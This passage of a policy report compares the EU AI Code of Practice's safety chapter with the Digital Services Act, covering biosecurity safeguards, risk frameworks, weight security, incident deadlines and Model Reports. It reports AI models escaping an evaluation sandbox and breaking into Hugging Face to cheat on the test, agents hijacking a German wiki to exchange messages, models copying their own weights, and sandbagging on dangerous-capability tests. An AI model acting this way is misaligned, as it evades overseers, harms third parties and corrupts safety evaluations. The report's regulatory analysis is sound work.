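If a new model could help a novice create a known biological weapon, OpenAI would place it in the middle of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. That tier covers models that give anyone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, have a "High" rating for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement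 Tier* (2026).

A provider that anticipates the problem can remove the most dangerous material from the training data, but deciding what to remove is difficult because vaccine researchers need much of the same biology. After training, the provider can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers to block any that the model fails to refuse.

These two layers can fail separately, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of the model before its release on 17 November. One test asked for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

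Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the classifiers would have compensated for the missing refusals. But the refusals had weakened from one model to the next, which testing only the finished product would not have revealed.

The provider can also stage access, so that vetted scientists get capabilities that the public does not. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life sciences model, alongside specific protections against biological and chemical misuse.

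The tool for others could be better software for spotting dangerous sequences, which the provider would offer to companies that make DNA to order. This would help even if the novice used a competitor's model. A quantitative guarantee would have to limit the probability that the model gives meaningful help, and "meaningful help" is very hard to define mathematically.

Measures for agents matter more at OpenAI's highest tier, which includes models that could do the laboratory work through connected equipment without human intervention. If such a model placed an order, an identifier might let the supplier trace the order to the model.

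Monitoring the model's reasoning could reveal a dangerous purpose behind a series of ordinary questions. It also helps detect whether a model deliberately did badly in the biological tests. Such a model would seem safer than it was, and the provider might never apply the other measures.

If the provider publishes the weights, it loses most of this protection. Before doing so, it would need good evidence that filtering had removed enough knowledge and that users could not easily restore it. Otherwise it would have to keep the weights private, because the Code allows a provider to proceed with a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

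### Preserving beneficial capabilities

The provider could reduce the biological risk quite effectively by making the model refuse every question about viruses, but the model would then be useless to many doctors and researchers. Recital (f) of the Code encourages targeted methods, which address a risk while maintaining beneficial capabilities. Signatories recognise that developing such methods is part of advancing the state of the art. The recital gives the example of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". According to the recital, targeted methods also take more technical effort and innovation than blunter ones.

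The recital adds no separate commitment, and Measure 5.1 does not mention excessive refusals. A signatory that blocked all questions about virology would probably satisfy the measure if the block was robust. Customers may do more to discourage excessive refusals, since they can switch to a model that answers their questions.

Providers have some targeted methods. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more broadly only with users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also measures unnecessary refusals together with unsafe answers, and reports that Astra improved on both. For GPT-Rosalind-6, it evaluated beneficial capabilities in areas such as medicinal chemistry and genomics.

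Data filtering is harder to judge by this standard. *Deep Ignorance* reports only a small loss of general capability, which is encouraging, but a test of general knowledge can miss damage confined to biomedicine. To measure that damage, a provider would have to train the model both with and without filtering and compare the two, and few companies would pay to do that for the largest models.

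## Which platform measures reappear in the Code, and were they borrowed?

Six of the eleven types of measure in Article 35(1) have at least a partial counterpart in the Code. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, contains no reference to Article 35, so the pairings and verdicts below are this report's interpretation. "Close" means the Code has the same kind of measure for much the same purpose, even if it applies to something different. "Partial" means the counterpart covers only part of the Article 35(1) measure or appears only in a recital.

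| Letter of Article 35(1) | Nearest counterpart in the Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Design and interface | Staged access (Measure 5.1) | Partial |
| (b) Terms and their enforcement | Licences and usage restrictions (4.2), tracking of breaches (3.5), model specification (7.1) | Close |
| (c) Content moderation | Input and output filters, training to refuse (5.1) | Partial |
| (d) Testing and adapting algorithms | Model evaluations (3.2), changes to the model's behaviour (5.1) | Close |
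| (e) Advertising | – | None |
| (f) Internal processes and supervision | Framework (Commitment 1), responsibilities (Commitment 8) | Close |
| (g) Trusted flaggers and dispute settlement | – | None |
| (h) Cooperation between companies | Recital (e) | Partial |
| (i) Awareness-raising and user information | – | None |
| (j) Protection of children | – | None |
| (k) Marking of deepfakes | Watermarks, but only as a monitoring aid (3.5) | None |

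These verdicts are about the content of the measures, not their legal weight. Filters, refusals and staged access are optional under the Code, like the lettered measures in Article 35, but signatories commit to evaluating their models, writing a framework and allocating responsibilities.

### Terms, moderation and testing

Model providers can write rules for other people's conduct and look for violations, much as platforms do with the terms and conditions in letter (b). If a model's risks are not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict the model (for example, by "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions") or withdraw it, as necessary. Measure 3.5's examples of monitoring after release include collecting information about breaches of those restrictions and the incidents that follow. But the licensee is often a business that has built the model into its own product, and the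 model provider may never deal with that business's customers.

Measure 7.1 adds rules for the model itself. The signatory must specify in its report to the AI Office how it intends the model to operate. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). A platform's terms similarly set out what users are allowed to do. A platform can suspend a user who breaks its terms, whereas a signatory whose model departs from its specification needs to train it further or improve the filter.

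Content moderation also resembles model filtering. Both block some material and allow the rest, usually with the help of software, and both sometimes block or allow the wrong things. But a platform acts on a post that somebody has already written, often after other people have seen it. A provider's filter can stop an answer before it reaches the user, and a model that refuses never produces the answer. The 24-hour benchmark for hate speech notices therefore has no sensible equivalent for a filter that works in a fraction of a second.

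The targets differ too. Letter (c) mentions illegal content in particular, while the Code's filters address systemic risk, whether or not the material is illegal. For example, a provider may want its model to withhold an accurate explanation of how to grow a pathogen, even if the same explanation would be lawful in a textbook. The match is only partial because much of letter (c) concerns how a platform handles notices, and filters and refusals work without them.

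Under both letter (d) and Measure 3.2, a company tests a complex system because nobody can predict its effects just by reading its source code. A platform testing its recommender system mainly wants to know what the system does with the posts and users it has. A model provider must also find out what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it, so testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, a process the Code calls elicitation. They must at least match the skill of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario, for example by giving the model extra tools or training it further. Otherwise, a low score might only reflect weak testing.

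Unlike letter (d), the Code also sets standards for these tests. Results must be accurate within the test, hold outside it and be reproducible. Signatories must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Suggested methods include human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

Article 35 lists testing as a mitigation, while the Code makes evaluations part of risk analysis, and the provider uses the results to decide whether it needs more mitigations. The second half of letter (d), adapting the algorithm, corresponds to a later step in the Code, in which the provider trains the model to behave differently.

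### Frameworks and responsibilities

Of the platform measures, letter (f) is closest to its counterparts in the Code, because both act on the company itself. The Code devotes two commitments to much the same subject, which letter (f) covers in a single line.

Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. The framework must describe the mitigations each risk level would require, and estimate when the company's models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached. It must also describe whether outsiders, such as governments, influence decisions to proceed with a model, and who inside the company is responsible for what. The signatory must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the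 market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The signatory reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The review must list and explain any instances in which the signatory did not follow the framework. A platform's risk assessment is also yearly, but it examines the service, while the framework review examines the signatory's method.

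Commitment 8 covers the people. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describes an arrangement that is presumed to satisfy it:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, and must not also run research or product development.
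- A head of internal audit or similar officer gives the board assurance that the system is adequate.

Smaller companies can use simpler versions. For example, a single board member may take on most of the oversight.

Measure 8.2 requires management to provide these people with staff, money, information and computing power. A platform's compliance team might not request computing power, but a safety team cannot test a large model properly without enough of it. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture. Its suggested indicators include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report risks to the authorities.

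How much of this a given company needs is still somewhat open. The European Commission's October 2026 report on the question, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, finds that Measure 8.1 most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist for it.

### Cooperation and design

The Code's counterpart to letter (h) is recital (e), in which signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and the importance of working with civil society, academics and the companies that license, modify or build on their models. Platforms and model providers have a similar reason to cooperate, since no company sees the whole of a risk that crosses company boundaries. Platforms mostly need to exchange warnings, because the same disinformation campaign can move from one service to another, while model providers would mainly share testing methods,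 along with information about how customers use the model.

The Code partly matches letter (h). Signing it is itself a form of cooperation through a common code, and the signatories' taskforce gives them a place to meet. But the recital does not commit signatories to any particular act and, unlike letter (h), does not mention crisis protocols.

Letter (a), on design, is the weakest of the six pairs. Redesigning an interface and staging access to a model both shape what people can do before any harm occurs. But a redesign typically changes what everyone on the service sees, while staged access changes who can use the model. For example, a provider can admit only vetted biologists without altering the product they use.

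The Code has no measure on the layout of a chat window or on features that keep people talking, probably because of its scope. Recital (b) limits the chapter to providers of models and excludes AI systems. Providers should still take the surrounding software into account when they assess and mitigate risk, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

### Did the drafters use the DSA as a model?

The final chapter never mentions the DSA. Each of its ten commitments opens by listing the legal provisions behind it, and all ten cite Article 55(1) of the AI Act. Most also cite one or more of that Act's recitals 110, 114 and 115, and the appendix on risks quotes the definitions in its Article 3. The only other EU laws the chapter names are the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the directive on whistleblowers.

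That silence is weak evidence, since drafters can use a source without citing it. The earlier drafts are more useful because the drafters annotated them. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 survey responses. The European Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) followed in March with 16 commitments on safety and security. The drafters had aimed to finish by 2 May 2025, but the final text came out in July, with ten such commitments.

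The third draft mentions the DSA twice. The copyright section cites it only for its definition of a search engine. The other mention is in a note on the list of risks that every signatory must assess, where the drafters explained that they had considered further risks and thought them serious, but found them "better addressed" elsewhere. They named other parts of the AI Act, the GDPR, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the largest digital companies). The DSA was therefore a reason to leave risks off the list. Nothing in the note suggests that the drafters looked to Article 35 for mitigations.

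They did name other models, quite freely:

- For security, they used levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.
- For incident reports, they adapted Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems.
- For openness about outside influence on a company's decisions, they cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary international commitments.
- For internal responsibilities, they cited risk management standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the US standards institute NIST and the Institute of Internal Auditors.

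The drafters were open about their sources, so they had no obvious reason to hide borrowing from another EU law. Working group members could still have drawn on experience with the DSA in discussions that the text does not record.

Comparing the third draft with the final text gives a further test. If Article 35 had been the template, revision might have brought the matching measures closer to it. They moved in several directions instead:

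| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing tools and best practices | Larger signatories must share them where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | A recital recognises the advantages of sharing |
| Staged release | Signatories must use best efforts to proceed in stages, as necessary | One of eight optional examples |
| Model specification | Three possible elements, given as examples | Four required elements, including the system prompt |
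| Internal responsibilities | Signatories may follow a named standard or a described structure | The described structure remains, without the named standards |

Cooperation, the subject of letter (h), is no longer binding. Staged release, the closest measure to letter (a), became optional, while the model specification became stricter. Among its safety mitigations, the third draft had also suggested a reputation system for AI agents, an idea familiar from online marketplaces. The final text suggests model identifications instead.

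The last row also shows that a missing citation proves little about whether a measure was borrowed. The final text no longer cites the standards on internal responsibilities, but it keeps the structure they support.

### The companies' own frameworks

The Code's main source is more likely to be the safety frameworks that AI companies had already written for themselves. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the think tank interface, describes the Code as the latest in a series of governance efforts that includes the voluntary commitments industry leaders signed at a summit in Seoul. Company frameworks typically contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, planned mitigations, conditions for pausing and governance arrangements. Commitment 1 calls for a document with nearly the same contents and nearly the same name.

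The most systematic evidence comes from Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford. For each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for relevant passages. They found such passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

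This shows that most of the draft had some precedent in the industry, but not that the drafters copied any given passage. Stelling and colleagues do not present their findings as evidence of legal compliance. A relevant quote can be much weaker than the measure beside it. Companies also took part in the consultations and workshops, so they and the drafters could have taken ideas from each other during the drafting.

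Measures could also pass from the Code back into company frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares some of the Code's governance measures with company frameworks. The OpenAI and Anthropic versions it uses date from April and May 2025, before the final Code. Those from Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind appeared between four days and about ten weeks after it.

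Still, the third draft contains direct signs of industry influence. The drafters said they were informed partly by industry best practice and providers' experience. They wanted signatories to consider other companies' published frameworks when updating their own, and remarked that publishing such documents was already common in the industry. They made no comparable remarks about what platforms do under Article 35.

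Commitment 8 fits this account less well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management, including practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The scores cover only published commitments, so companies may have had such staff without mentioning them. Even so, the drafters are unlikely to have found the full structure of Measure 8.1 in those frameworks.

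Ordinary corporate risk management is a more likely source. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which the third draft cites, business managers own risks, a separate function supports and monitors them, internal auditors check the result, and a governing body oversees all three. Measure 8.1 contains the same four responsibilities. The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 also relates its measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

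Article 41 of the DSA, rather than Article 35, requires a very large platform to have a compliance function that is independent of its operational functions and has access to the management body. This resembles the Code's rule that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products. But separating those roles is standard in corporate governance, so both rules could have come from there.

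### Likeness without copying

The shared overall structure is also poor evidence of copying. Under both sets of rules, a company identifies risks, judges how probable and severe they are, takes measures and keeps records. A risk manager at a bank or an airline would recognise that sequence, and ISO published a general standard for it in 2018, four years before the EU adopted the DSA.

Shared distinctive features would be better evidence of borrowing, and in these the Code looks much more like the company frameworks. Like them, it has capability thresholds and conditions for not proceeding with a model, but it has none of the DSA's more distinctive mechanisms, such as trusted flaggers or out-of-court dispute bodies. On the available evidence, the drafters did not borrow measures from Article 35.

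If the DSA influenced the Code, it most likely did so through the AI Act. In 2024 the EU's legislators required model providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, less than two years after they had given very large platforms similar duties, also for "systemic risks". The Code's drafters had to build on that wording regardless of their view of Article 35.

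## Which duties in the Code are new?

Four duties in the Code have no counterpart among the measures in Article 35. A signatory must not proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. It must also protect its models from theft, report serious incidents within days, and give the AI Office a detailed report on each model around the time of release. The closest rules for platforms are in other articles of the DSA or in other EU laws.

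### A condition for release

Under Commitment 4, a signatory can proceed with developing a model, using it or placing it on the market only after determining that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The condition can therefore apply to a model that only the company's own staff will ever use.

Each signatory sets its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, it defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above any the model has reached, so the signatory has to plan for a more dangerous model before it has one. It may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four specified risks. It must then justify how its method keeps each risk, and all of them together, at an acceptable level.

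A company must also leave a safety margin, because the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the mitigations. Suppose a company sets a tier at a 40% success rate for novices using the model on a laboratory task, and its tests show 32%. If better prompts and tools raised the success rate with earlier models by about ten percentage points within months of release, the company should treat the new model as having reached the tier.

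A signatory can still release a model that has reached a tier if the mitigations planned for that tier make the risk acceptable. If they do not, or foreseeably soon will not, the signatory must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the mitigation and assessment before going ahead.

The condition is strict in form, but the Code sets no maximum level of acceptable risk. One signatory could accept a probability of disaster that another would reject, and both could follow the Code if they justified their criteria. The AI Office does not license models, so a signatory that finds its own model acceptable can release it without waiting for the Office to reply.

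The closest rule in the DSA is the Article 34 duty to assess risks before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The article does not specify any assessment result that would rule out a launch. The platform must mitigate the risks under Article 35, but it does not have to declare the remaining risk acceptable.

The Commission enforced this duty against TikTok in 2024. That April, the company launched TikTok Lite, an app with a rewards programme, in France and Spain. Adult users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, particularly addiction, and that weak age checks let children take part. It opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the programme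 while it investigated.

TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later. It also committed to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding in August 2024 and closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law.

A feature can therefore be withdrawn quickly under the DSA too. But the Commission acted after the launch, and its legal complaint was mainly that the assessment and mitigations were missing. If TikTok had produced a careful assessment that found the risk tolerable, the Commission would have had to challenge the quality of the assessment or the strength of the measures. The Code would have required a signatory to decide before the launch whether the risk was acceptable, and to stop if it was not.

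### Protecting the model from theft

Commitment 6 requires security mitigations against model theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The main asset to protect is the model weights, because a provider has no more control over a thief who copies them than over someone who downloads a published model. A stolen recommender system would be much less dangerous, because it does little without the platform's users and posts.

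A signatory first sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code describes the outside attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This group already has substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

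This description closely follows the third of five security levels in a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. The two higher levels cover operations by states with strong cyber capabilities. The Code requires protection against "other expected threat actors", so a signatory that expects a foreign intelligence service to attempt theft must plan for it. A signatory that does not expect this needs to plan only for the ten professionals, although their €1 million budget is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

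Appendix 4 contains the specific protections. Those for the weights include a secure register of every device that holds a copy, encryption in storage and in transit, and limits on which people and programs have access. Signatories should also harden the interfaces that can reach the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. If the weights take up one terabyte and a connection can send no more than one megabyte a second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

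To protect against insiders, the appendix calls for background checks on people who could access the weights, and for training in how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It also treats the model as a possible insider, because a capable model might try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. The protection against this is a sandbox, a closed environment where the model can run programs without reaching the rest of the network.

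Article 35 lets providers choose among its lettered measures, but the Code requires signatories to implement each of these protections or an alternative that achieves the same objective. A signatory that replaces a protection because it does not suit its systems must justify the alternative to the AI Office. Signatories can also phase the protections in as the model becomes more capable.

The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal what a better free model already offers. A closed model that was covered becomes exempt once someone publishes the weights of a more capable one.

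The exemption does not specify, however, whether a model counts as inferior if it is worse than a downloadable rival at most tasks but better at biology. Since the commitment exists to keep systemic risks acceptable, a cautious reader would compare the models on the dangerous capabilities first.

The DSA has no general duty to secure a platform's systems. The closest provision is Article 34, which requires a provider to consider how deliberate manipulation of its service, for example through fake accounts, affects the risks. But large social networks, marketplaces and search engines already have cybersecurity duties under the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's general law on network security. Commitment 6 is therefore new compared with the DSA, but less so compared with EU law as a whole. It stands out for describing the attacker in detail and for treating the model itself as a possible threat.

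### Reporting serious incidents within days

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets specific deadlines for these reports, which run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

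| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

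The Code gives providers longer to report a death than a cyber-attack. The deadlines seem to reflect how quickly the authorities could limit further damage, rather than how bad the harm is. It may also take longer to connect a model to a death.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and the response, but the root cause analysis can follow later. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the template the Commission has published for these reports.

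When the Code appeared in July 2025, only the EU and China required incidents involving general-purpose AI to be reported, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service of any size to "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned if it learns something that makes it suspect that someone has committed, or may be about to commit, a crime threatening a person's life or safety. For example, it would have to report a post in which a user announces an attack on a school. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, by contrast, a signatory reports harm to which its own product contributed, whether or not anyone committed a crime, and it reports mainly to the regulator that supervises it.

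The DSA has no matching duty for a platform to notify the Commission within days if its recommender system causes a serious harm. Other laws might require the platform to report it. NIS 2, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant security incident, which is a shorter deadline than any in the Code.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident involving two OpenAI models in July 2026 was an early test of these deadlines. The models escaped from their sandbox during an internal OpenAI evaluation of their hacking abilities. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the evaluation. The attack involved tens of thousands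 of automated actions over a weekend, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

This was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, so the five-day deadline applied. The two-day deadline applies only to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which nobody seems to have alleged. OpenAI's initial report was due on 21 July if it first suspected its models on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure, or on 18 July if it had worked out their involvement from its own logs three days earlier. A public announcement would not have met either deadline, because the report must go to the AI Office.

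Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the attack, but doesn't give the date. Whether OpenAI met the deadline depends on when it first suspected its models and when the notification arrived.

The AI Office's information about two other incidents is patchier:

- **The German wiki.** In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German website and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv reports that the company did not notify the AI Office. But a Commission spokesperson had said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The spokesperson's statement is probably the better evidence, since it comes from the recipient. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, as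 The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes.
- **RubyGems.** Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted this software registry in May, partly by trying to exploit a security flaw. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report by 18 September. OpenAI's account is that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

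Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The AI Act leaves some room for that reading. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its outcomes, such as death, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list cyber-attacks separately. A cyber-attack that exposes data but does little damage fits the Code's wording better than the Act's.

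It is also unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face incident. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that it probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is placed on the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take the opposite view of this incident but warn that future ones may not be reportable.

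The facts favour Bastians and Herbosch. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance emphasises in *After an AI Broke Into Hugging Face* that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. According to the broadcaster DW, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July. A test of a model already on sale is hard to describe as testing "prior to" its release, even if the test was internal. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, although an escape from a laboratory does not quite fit the usual meaning of that phrase.

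If only unreleased models had taken part, Küsters would have the better argument. That would be an odd result, because companies often discover dangerous abilities before release, when they know least about a model. The Code is more sensible here, since Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which under recital (a) includes development before release. As a signatory, OpenAI agreed to report such incidents even if the Act does not require it. But breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine, so the dispute over Article 2(8) still matters.

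Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the incident also came just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports from Euronews that the AI Office has since found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their incidents were insufficient, and has sent formal requests for information.

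The escape also shows a limit of Commitment 6. The appendix recommends sandboxes for the stated purpose of stopping a model from copying itself out. OpenAI had a sandbox, but its models attacked someone else's systems, and there is no sign that they took their own weights. Preventing that kind of escape fits more naturally under the safety mitigations of Commitment 5 and the assessment of loss of control.

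### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The core of the report is a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The signatory must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which the AI Office can check later. For example, if the justification depends on a filter catching nearly all dangerous requests, a published jailbreak that defeats the filter would undermine the justification.

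The report contains the evidence behind the justification, including:

- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- a comparison of the risks with the mitigations in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
- the security goal, the safety and security mitigations, and the limitations of the safety mitigations;
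- any available reports from external evaluators and independent security reviewers;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how its abilities may change.

Random samples are useful because they stop a company from showing only its best examples. Five samples is a small number, but the AI Office can ask for more.

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the full report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version that includes the justification. The public may therefore be using the model before the AI Office receives the test results.

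A signatory updates the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed. If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

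Very large platforms report on a slower cycle but more openly. Article 42 of the DSA requires them to send their risk assessments, mitigation measures and audit reports to the Commission and the national supervisor. They must also publish these within three months of receiving the audit report, though they can remove confidential information and details whose publication would weaken security. The first assessments were due in August 2023 and became public about 15 months later, in November 2024.

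The public gets less information about models under the Code than it gets about platforms under the DSA. A signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its mitigations. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a filter fails would help attackers. But the signatory makes the first judgment about what is necessary, and outsiders who have not seen the report can hardly dispute it. The Model Report is more useful to the regulator than DSA reporting because it provides evidence near the time of release, but it is less useful to journalists and researchers.

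### Who makes the political choices?

Both laws leave much to companies' judgment. The legal scholar Andrea Palumbo argues that this may conflict with the EU's founding treaties. Griffin, discussed earlier, worries that companies will manage risks in their own favour. Palumbo's objection concerns who is entitled to make these judgments, so it would apply even to a company with good motives.

The argument starts from the principle that only the EU's legislature can make political choices. In *Meroni*, a 1958 case about powers given to private bodies, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legislature or an institution can delegate clearly defined powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to balance conflicting aims. With such discretion, the delegate's choices would replace those of the body that delegated the power. The Court later applied similar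 reasoning to EU agencies in *Short Selling*.

Palumbo then argues that the legislature has told companies to settle political questions under the name of risk management. To manage systemic risk, a company has to decide what counts as harm to civic discourse, public health or "society as a whole", none of which the laws define closely, and how much of one good to give up for another. A bank's supervisor can check its capital against a set figure, and a chemicals regulator can measure toxicity, but there is no comparable measure of damage to public debate.

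The Code makes the objection more concrete, since Commitment 4 requires a signatory to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that releases a model that helps medical researchers but slightly raises the chance of a biological attack is deciding what risk the public should bear for that benefit. Most of the public has no say in the decision, and people outside the company may never see the full reasoning.

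The main reply is that the company's choice is not final, since the Commission can contest it under both laws. For AI models, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers as a series of escalating steps that begins with requests for documents. The TikTok Lite case, under the Digital Services Act, shows that such pressure can work. Defenders can add that the law often makes companies, such as toy manufacturers, judge the safety of their own products, and that this is not usually seen as giving them a legislature's role.

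The comparison with toys is only partly convincing. People largely agree on what it means for a toy to injure a child, but they disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation, and a company that draws that line affects political speech.

Supervision does not fully answer Palumbo's objection either. If the Commission overrules a company on a question of values, the political choice passes from the company to an executive body, and the legislature still has not made it. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legislature can let the Commission supplement a law only on non-essential points. Husovec's argument that the Commission cannot use Article 35 of the Digital Services Act to create content rules for lawful speech rests on a similar concern.

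Another practical difficulty is that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, by Stan's count, and gets much of its information from the companies. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

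The reply is strongest where the parties agree on the aim and can measure progress towards it. If a signatory claims that a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with a pathogen, the AI Office can test the claim, and a court can review the result. The reply is much weaker for harmful manipulation or effects on democracy, where the parties dispute the aim itself. The legislature could answer part of the objection by setting some limits in law, such as a maximum acceptable probability of a mass-casualty attack. It may have left the choice to others partly because it would have to defend such a number in public.

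## Which platform measures does the Code leave out?

The Code has no counterpart to five of the lettered measures in Article 35(1): those on advertising, trusted flaggers and dispute settlement, user information, children, and deepfakes. It also has no specific rule on recommender systems, although its testing rules resemble the general part of letter (d). Most of these gaps exist because the Code applies to models rather than services. Other EU rules cover much of what it leaves out, but trusted flaggers are harder to replace.

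### Gaps that come from regulating models

A model has no feed, no advertising space and no parental settings. Those belong to a product, and the company that runs the product may not be the one that provides the model. The main rules that apply instead are:

| Subject | Online platforms | AI products in general |
|---|---|---|
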